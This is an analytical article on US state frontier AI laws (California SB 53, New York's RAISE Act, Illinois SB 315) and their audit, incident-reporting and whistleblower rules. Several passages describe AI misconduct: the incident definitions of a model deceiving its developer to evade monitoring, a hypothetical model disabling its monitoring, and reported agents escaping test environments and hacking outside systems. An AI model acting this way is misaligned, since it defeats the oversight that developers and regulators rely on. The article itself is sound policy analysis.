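SB 53's main part is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count toward the total. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

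Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The legislature set no minimum standard for any of these topics.

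Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can put all this in its system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

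Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The July text would have made companies publish the assessments.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
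- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Frontier developers of any size have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can also file reports, but the office does not have to review those.

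The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A startup that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that section for failing to.

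The law also bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. If the legislature provides funding, the 14-member CalCompute consortium has until January 1, 2027, to design the public computing cluster.

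### The two bills side by side

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Moved from model cost to company revenue |
| Scale of harm | "Mass casualties" or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Weakened on damage; casualties now have a number |
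| Published safety plan | Must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own standard and must follow it | Weakened |
| Reasonable care and release ban | Both | Neither | Dropped |
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | No rule | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule | Dropped |
| Compliance statement | Signed by a senior officer and sent to the attorney general | Unsigned transparency report on the company's website | Moved and weakened |
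| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general; nobody need be hurt | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; most kinds require harm | Moved and weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, officers, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk | Weakened |
| Anonymous internal channel | All covered developers | Large frontier developers | Kept for the largest |
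| Regulator | Nine-member board approves binding thresholds | Department of Technology gives advice | Weakened |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | No rule | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required | Weakened for disasters, stricter for paperwork |
| CalCompute | Consortium designs it, if funded | The same, with a deadline a year later | Kept |

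A trace of the duty of care remains in SB 53's opening findings, where the legislature wrote that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 1047 would have let courts enforce that idea, but SB 53 does not make it an enforceable duty.

SB 53 is also stricter in a few respects. Under SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, a missing document that caused no harm or imminent threat could have led to a court order but not a civil penalty, whereas SB 53 allows a fine. SB 53 has an emergency deadline that SB 1047 lacked, and it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

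### One incident under both texts

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has released a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $150 million to train. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 5, 2026, its staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to disable monitoring. The deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, but nobody is hurt.

SB 1047 would have covered the model, regardless of the company's revenue, because its training exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. SB 53 covers the model because of the operations alone, and the company's $2 billion in revenue puts it in the upper tier.

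SB 1047 would have required a large AI developer to have a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training a model, test it and add safeguards before release, sign a compliance statement within 30 days of release, and undergo an audit during 2026. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report at release, and summarize any assessments of the risks from internal use.

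SB 1047 would have required the company to report the incident itself to the attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 8. The deadline could have been earlier, because the 72-hour period would have started when the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. If engineers had seen convincing logs on Friday morning, that period would have ended on Monday, just as the staff confirmed the problem.

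Under SB 53, the company has until Tuesday, January 20, to report to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, January 6, two days earlier than the deadline SB 1047 would have set.

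If the company misses the deadline, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its annual revenue. Breaking its own framework would be a separate violation with its own cap. Under SB 1047, a late report that caused no harm and no imminent threat would have carried no civil penalty. If it did cause harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached $15 million (10 percent of $150 million) for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

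The outcomes differ more if the incident is a theft. Suppose thieves copy the model's weights over the weekend and nobody has been hurt yet. SB 1047 would have required a report by Thursday if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53's July text would have allowed 15 days. The signed law requires no report, because the theft has not led to death or injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. The committee's example of an emergency was a developer discovering that its model had helped create a bioweapon. On a plain reading of the final definitions, that discovery would not trigger the 24-hour rule until the weapon had hurt somebody.

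If the developer had only $40 million in revenue, SB 1047 would have applied in full, while SB 53 would require only the short transparency report, incident reports, truthful statements and whistleblower protection. At the price in this example, 10^26 operations cost $50 million, so a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. SB 53 covers models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

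### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The whistleblower rules were among the first parts of SB 53, and they became much narrower in September. The July text protected a developer's employees in general, and it counted contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as employees if they worked on catastrophic risk. The signed law protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

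The Assembly committee noted in its September analysis that the new definition of who is protected excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws. The committee's list of changes mentioned only contractors, but the definition also excludes many of the company's own staff. An engineer who trains models, or a manager who sees someone suppress a warning, was protected in July but lost that protection in September unless their job included managing the risks the bill covers. The July text also barred contracts that stopped outside safety testers from going to the attorney general, and the final text dropped that ban.

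The legislature narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections more than the trade groups had asked. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to calling contractors employees because that could confuse their legal status in other settings. They suggested the term "covered person", which would include both employees and contractors. The legislature adopted the word "covered" but left out contractors. The groups still told the committee in September that existing whistleblower law was enough and that the new rules created a special standard for one industry.

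Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, still protects workers outside the definition. When Wiener narrowed the definition, he added a sentence to the bill confirming that other employees can use that section to report violations of SB 53. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it. For the largest developers, this mostly closes the gap the panel had found between breaking a company policy and breaking the law.

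SB 53 doesn't protect an ordinary employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, such as a serious risk that a vague framework doesn't address. Bullock and Arnold's warning that a company could reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies therefore applies again.

Covered employees have fairly strong protection. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. This is nearly the test Bullock and Arnold had recommended. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, and they can use the attorney general's existing hotline. In a retaliation case, the worker only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A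 worker who wins can recover attorney's fees.

Supporters said little about the workers who lost protection. Wiener's September statement described the rules as protecting covered employees who report a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's letter praised "clear whistleblower protections" and did not mention the narrower definition. In July, Secure AI Project and its allies had argued that the bill followed the panel's advice by letting employees report dangers that broke no law, but after September it let only some employees do so.

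### Whether the law gave up too much

The committee that had strengthened SB 53 in July criticized the amended bill in September, calling it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its enforcement "much more lenient". It also noted that the deleted audits had matched the panel's emphasis on independent evaluation. The September amendments do not address the committee's July argument that transparency means little without someone to verify it, and that accountability should not have to wait for a disaster.

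Anthropic supported the final version. It told the committee that SB 53 replaced the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure and would legally require what leading companies already did voluntarily. Without such a law, it wrote, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Wiener said the bill showed that "safety does not stifle success". In July, Secure AI Project and its allies had stressed that the requirements were "minimal" compared with what large companies were already doing.

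The claim that SB 53's duties add little to existing practice was meant to reassure industry, but critics could use it as an argument against the law. If the claim is right, the law's main value is in preventing companies from abandoning that practice, which it does only in part. A company cannot quietly drop its framework or ignore it, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic pointed to this weakness of transparency rules in 2024, but its letter on SB 53 does not mention it.

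Business groups thought the law still demanded too much. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also said quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and could attract hackers. But the opposition was milder than in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticized SB 1047 under their own names, while the committee's September 2025 list of registered opponents included trade associations but no AI developers.

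The trade groups also repeated Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that the law would miss some dangerous models. The objection fits SB 53 better, because a small company with a very expensive model would have had the full duties under SB 1047 but has only a few under SB 53. The legislature conceded the point in its findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that in 2024 he had objected less to which models SB 1047 covered than to how much it required of their developers.

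## Why did New York rewrite its own bill to match California's?

On June 12, 2025, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill that was much stricter than California's SB 53, which Newsom signed more than three months later. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed New York's bill in December, after legislators promised to replace its text with one based on California's.

### What the sponsors proposed and what passed

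Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 5, 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The first draft, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), borrowed heavily from SB 1047, including its safety and security protocol, its four kinds of reportable incident, its 72-hour deadline and its bar on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its board and its checks on computing customers.

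The draft applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, the draft required an annual outside audit with a published report, and its whistleblower protection covered contractors, officers and advisers as well as employees. The attorney general could seek a penalty of 5 percent of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Those rates were half of SB 1047's, but the New York draft did not require any harm or imminent threat first.

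Legislators amended the bill twice before the vote. The first amended version still included audits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York State Assembly*. The version that passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), has neither audits nor whistleblower protection. California's law cannot explain these cuts, because Wiener did not add transparency rules to SB 53 until July 8, after New York's vote.

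The sponsors also replaced the percentage penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These match the old maximums for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing and are lower for one that has spent more, so the change favored the biggest spenders.

The bill still required much more than disclosure. It kept SB 1047's rules on repeatable tests and safeguards before release, and SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model.

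### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it in return for changes, which the legislature then makes in a second bill called a chapter amendment. The changes may be technical or alter a bill's basic intent, as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany explained in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023). Hochul uses the method often. In 2025 she vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills the legislature passed, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

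Much of Hochul's leverage came from timing. Once the governor asks for a bill, she has ten days to act on it while the legislature is in session and 30 days when it is not, and a bill still awaiting action at the end of the year dies, as Andrews explained in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul did not ask for the RAISE Act until December. If she had acted in the summer, there would have been no California law to copy. The delay also left the sponsors about ten days to negotiate, and she would probably have vetoed the bill if they had failed to reach a deal.

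Hochul could write new text, although legislators had to agree to it. That made the process different from a line-item veto, which only removes things, though Dayen compared the two in The American Prospect.

The governor also takes a risk, because she signs before the amendments pass. On December 19 Hochul signed the June text, including its release ban and $10 million fines, and relied on legislators to replace it in the new year. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Polk (2026) described passage of the agreed amendments as a condition of her approval.

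Governor Kathy Hochul signed the chapter amendment, S8828, on March 27, 2026. It repealed and replaced the text passed in June 2025, and moved the effective date from 90 days after the original was signed to January 1, 2027. The ninetieth day had already passed on March 19, so on a plain reading the original RAISE Act was in force for eight days. That probably made no practical difference, since the companies knew a replacement was coming.

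### What Hochul proposed and what the sponsors won back

Hochul's opening proposal replaced the whole bill with the language of California's SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky reported in the online publication Transformer. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law. At first neither side would move, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if the proposal was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy. The final deal followed her text on most points.

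| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
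| Events to report | Include those that only raise the risk of harm | Most kinds require harm | Most kinds require harm |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul got the revenue test she asked for to decide which developers the law covers. The sponsors had preferred a test based on computing cost because many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Her text also dropped the June bill's rule on distilled models. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly used distillation. That complaint probably overstates the loss, because the June bill would have covered a company that distilled a frontier model only if the company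 had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

The text copied from California is broader than the June bill in one respect. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold, some of which had no duties under the June bill, must now publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers.

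Hochul removed the release ban, and the sponsors could not get it back. Lapowsky pointed out that a company could now release a model that had failed its own safety tests. That is right unless the company's framework rules it out, because New York copied California's requirement that large developers comply with the frameworks they publish. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concluded that the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". That is fair about transparency, but the law no longer includes the release ban or the duty to add safeguards, which both regulated conduct.

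The sponsors' clearest win was keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though it no longer covers many of the events it originally applied to. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they also took credit for requiring a report as soon as a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

The June bill would have required a large developer to report a theft of model weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law uses SB 53's list of incidents, so developers must report a theft only if it has led to death or injury. When an incident must be reported in both states, New York's deadline falls 12 days before California's.

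Hochul proposed a maximum fine of $1 million for any violation, and the sponsors raised it to $3 million for repeat violations. The higher maximum is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The attorney general also lost the June bill's express power to seek court orders, which might have mattered more than the fines if a company was about to release a dangerous model.

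Copying California's law made New York's stricter in one respect. A risk now counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, while the June bill required at least 100.

### A new office that neither bill had

The sponsors also won a new office that was in neither their June bill nor SB 53. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and must publish an annual report from 2028. Large developers share its costs proportionally. Every two years they must also file a statement that names their main owners and lists contacts for the regulator, and they can be penalized $1,000 for each day without one.

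The office can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to its law. Gounardes cited this broader authority when he told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". A future administration could require more information from developers without going back to the legislature. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". But the rulemaking section mentions extra reporting and publication and no such safeguards, so a company would have good grounds to challenge a rule requiring them, and Hochul might need a new law.

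Some smaller changes also give New York's regulator more information and control. California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. Developers in California can set their own reasonable schedule for summaries of internal risk, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule. The office may also pass reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

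Registration was open by mid-November 2026, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's law is weaker for workers, though, than the California law Hochul copied, because SB 53 protects at least some whistleblowers and the amended RAISE Act protects none. Gounardes's claim to have the strongest law therefore holds for supervision and speed of reporting, but not for protecting the workers most likely to know that something is wrong.

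### The case for copying California

Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, told Route Fifty that if New York had a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard". Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the bill, calling the result a "unified benchmark" (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). Andrews reported that OpenAI, which had warned in 2024 about a patchwork of state laws, welcomed the pairing of the two states, and that Anthropic also expressed support.

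Matching California's law saved companies duplicate work. Davis Polk advised them to reuse the compliance work they had done for California. New York's June text would have required them to write a second kind of safety plan, apply a second definition of a reportable incident and keep more detailed test records. But the case for uniformity does not settle which state's rules everyone should follow, because companies would have avoided the same duplication if California had raised its requirements to New York's. Hochul's choice is easier to explain by timing, since SB 53 was already law and companies were preparing to comply with it.

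A second argument is that matching laws are harder for the federal government to attack. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. When two large states have nearly the same rules, it is harder to call state laws a patchwork, and a disclosure law is a less inviting target than a ban on releasing models. But a court that struck down a requirement in SB 53 would probably have the same reason to strike down New York's copy. The timing also doesn't suggest that this was Hochul's main motive. She sent her proposal two days before the order, although Trump had already said it was coming. Berman and Oberfield saw her signature as an act of defiance and expected legal challenges anyway.

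MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggested that limiting the law to models developed or operated in New York might help it survive a challenge. That may be so, but the June bill already had that limit, so New York did not need California's text to get it.

### Whether California's law became a ceiling

One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would turn it into the ceiling. Because the largest developers already had to comply in California, Lapowsky considered a copy largely redundant, and a source saw little difference between signing one and vetoing the bill. That criticism was fair to the opening proposal but is too harsh on the final law, which has its own regulator and a much shorter deadline. Even an exact copy would have had some value, because New York's attorney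 general could act if California's did not, and New York's law would remain if California repealed or weakened its own.

Bores said the deal had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and he was right about reporting and supervision. But New York ended up with the same requirements as California for making a model safe, after dropping every such duty in the June bill that went further than SB 53.

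Critics blamed lobbying. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, Dayen reported. Leading the Future, a political group that received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress. But Bores had also held a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised $250,000, and her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, which would mean Hochul went further than the local industry had asked. Most of this comes from unnamed people who disliked her changes. It shows that the industry had access to Hochul and wanted a law like California's, but not that money caused the changes.

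Legislators did not treat the deal as final. On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced a Senate bill that would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, a requirement much like the audits he and Bores had given up before their earlier bill reached Hochul (New York State Senate, 2026).

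## Did independent audits and other dropped duties come back?

Gounardes proposed outside verification for New York in May 2026, and later that month Illinois legislators voted to require it in their state. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits. Wiener had cut an audit requirement from SB 53, and the RAISE Act's sponsors had cut one before New York's vote.

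Two months later, Newsom also began returning to duties he had rejected in 2024. California has enacted less than Illinois so far, but a state report released in November recommends going further.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois took most of its law from California and New York. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) compares the three laws and found that their definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk are essentially the same. Illinois's rules on safety frameworks and its narrow whistleblower protection follow California's. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the filing that names a developer's owners, the shared fees and the maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones all match New York's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and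 colleagues, 2026) describes New York's threshold as 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, but those figures come from the June 2025 text, which New York has since replaced.

Only the audit is new. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

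The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read material on the developer's premises, restrict notes and copies, and impose confidentiality.

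In its report, the auditor must describe and explain every material deviation from the act and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have real authority. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain its methods, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

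Much of this closely resembles SB 1047's audit, including the rule on keeping reports. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the full report for as long as they offered the model, plus five years, and Illinois requires them to keep it for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years. Because the two share such specific wording, Illinois's law is a successor of SB 1047 as well as a copy of SB 53, although the text may have reached Illinois through the first draft of New York's bill, which also borrowed from SB 1047.

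### Why two developers supported it

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), they argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, no established methods for auditing frontier developers and no settled safety standards.

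OpenAI's support was the bigger surprise, since it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and warned of a patchwork of state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that OpenAI now sees nearly identical state laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". That explains why OpenAI supported the parts Illinois copied, but not why it supported the audit, which makes Illinois's law different from the other two.

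A more likely reason is that the audit requires little of a company that already follows its published safety practices. Anthropic had complained to Newsom in 2024 that nothing stopped a company from inaccurately describing its safety work, and an auditor with access to internal records could catch that. By September 2026 both companies had said they would commit to outside monitoring anyway, so a legal requirement would mostly affect competitors that had not done so.

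### A company's own promises or an outside standard

The Illinois act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but, like SB 53, sets no minimum for how strict a framework must be. An audit of compliance with the act therefore mostly checks whether a company did what its own framework promised.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 percent. An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and added the safeguards when they were due. If a model scored 75 percent and the developer released it without safeguards, the auditor would find the developer fully compliant. An auditor applying an outside standard would also ask whether 80 percent was a sensible limit, whether the test was hard enough, and whether the safeguards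 worked.

SB 1047's audit would have been closer to this second kind, despite its similar wording. Its auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care and barred the release of unreasonably risky models. Illinois brought back the audit but not those duties, so its audit is less demanding.

Auditing companies against their own promises also encourages them to make vague ones. The NYU center gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", a commitment no auditor could find it had broken. Companies that write precise commitments risk a bad report that companies with vague ones can avoid. Publication offers some protection, because customers, journalists and the attorney general can see how little a framework commits a company to, but only if they read it.

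The center still thought Illinois had made a reasonable start. Experts do not agree on safety benchmarks, so auditors required to judge whether a model was safe enough would have had no written standard to apply. The center urged other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. That order seems right, but an audit that finds a company has kept its promises could easily lead the public to think its models are safe.

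### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the organizations and auditors that assess AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a process for the state to designate independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

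AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", meaning assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Government Operations Agency must set up a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and that nobody may carry out a covered audit without registering from that date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes an earlier version of the bill that would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website.

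Neither law requires any company to hire an assessor, according to *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Frontier developers can still assess themselves. California did require independent audits that month in SB 1119, which covers child safety on companion chatbots, but not for the models that SB 53 regulates.

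An earlier version of McNerney's bill, analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to write two sets of criteria. Minimum compliance standards would have covered what California law already required, and advanced safety standards would have identified systems that substantially exceeded it. Independent verification organizations would have been what the committee called "super-auditors", qualified to apply the higher standard. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, as the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had also done. The two laws keep some of the division, with registered auditors checking legal compliance and verification organizations assessing safety.

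Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. OpenAI supported both bills and also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

California is the third state with a system of state-recognized assessors, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California sets rules for assessors but doesn't require AI companies to use them, so the law firm's description of all three states as "imposing" an auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations could mislead readers about California. Recognition can still matter under a voluntary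 scheme, because a customer, insurer or court may trust a report more if the state has vetted its author.

Illinois requires an audit, but its act describes a qualified auditor only in general terms and leaves each developer to choose one. California, by contrast, will have vetted assessors that frontier developers are not required to hire.

### Newsom's order of September 18

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. He acted after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that some of the measures Newsom wanted to study came from the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

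The CalMatters headline suggests that agencies would write binding rules, but the order does not tell them to. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to consider the feasibility and likely effect of at least four changes:

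- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations inside their labs for regular audits and evaluations
- requiring outside verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list of events developers must report

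SB 1047 had included a version of each, though it would not have stationed auditors in the labs. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers could fall outside the definition.

The order gave the Government Operations Agency three deadlines, two of them earlier than the ones legislators had chosen.

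| Due date | What the agency must deliver | Deadline in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Recommendations for changing state AI safety law | None |
| May 1, 2027 | Application rules and criteria for independent verification organizations | January 1, 2028 |
| December 1, 2027 | Main work on the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 |

The Governor of California's press release for the order, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), said the experts might consider having third parties write safety plans for frontier companies. The order itself refers only to verifying plans that the companies have written, which is a much smaller change.

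Newsom justified his new position with the kind of evidence he had found missing in 2024. His order cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and agents that had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also cites calls from company leaders for stricter regulation. These events addressed the objection about evidence in his veto message, but not his objection to SB 1047's method of selecting models. Anthropic's prediction to him in August 2024 that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years had held up fairly well.

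Politics probably helped too. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028 and contrasted his order with President Trump's inaction. He was also due to leave office in January 2027, so his successor would have to handle most of the consequences.

### What the state recommended in November

Newsom announced the experts on September 23. They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. None of them had led the 2024 panel, which took almost nine months to produce principles. The order gave the agency just over eight weeks to produce specific changes.

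The state released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes it, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), another republished CalMatters article, lists more of its proposals. The proposals cover most of the duties California had dropped since 2024.

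| Duty in SB 1047 | State laws by December 2026 | Recommended for California |
|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Required in Illinois from 2028; optional in California | Mandatory testing and verification by licensed assessors |
| Ability to shut down a model | None of the three frontier laws | Developers must demonstrate it, and the state could order a shutdown |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, even without harm | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California; most kinds require harm | 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents |
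| Whistleblower protection for contractors | None of the three frontier laws | Contractors and former employees |
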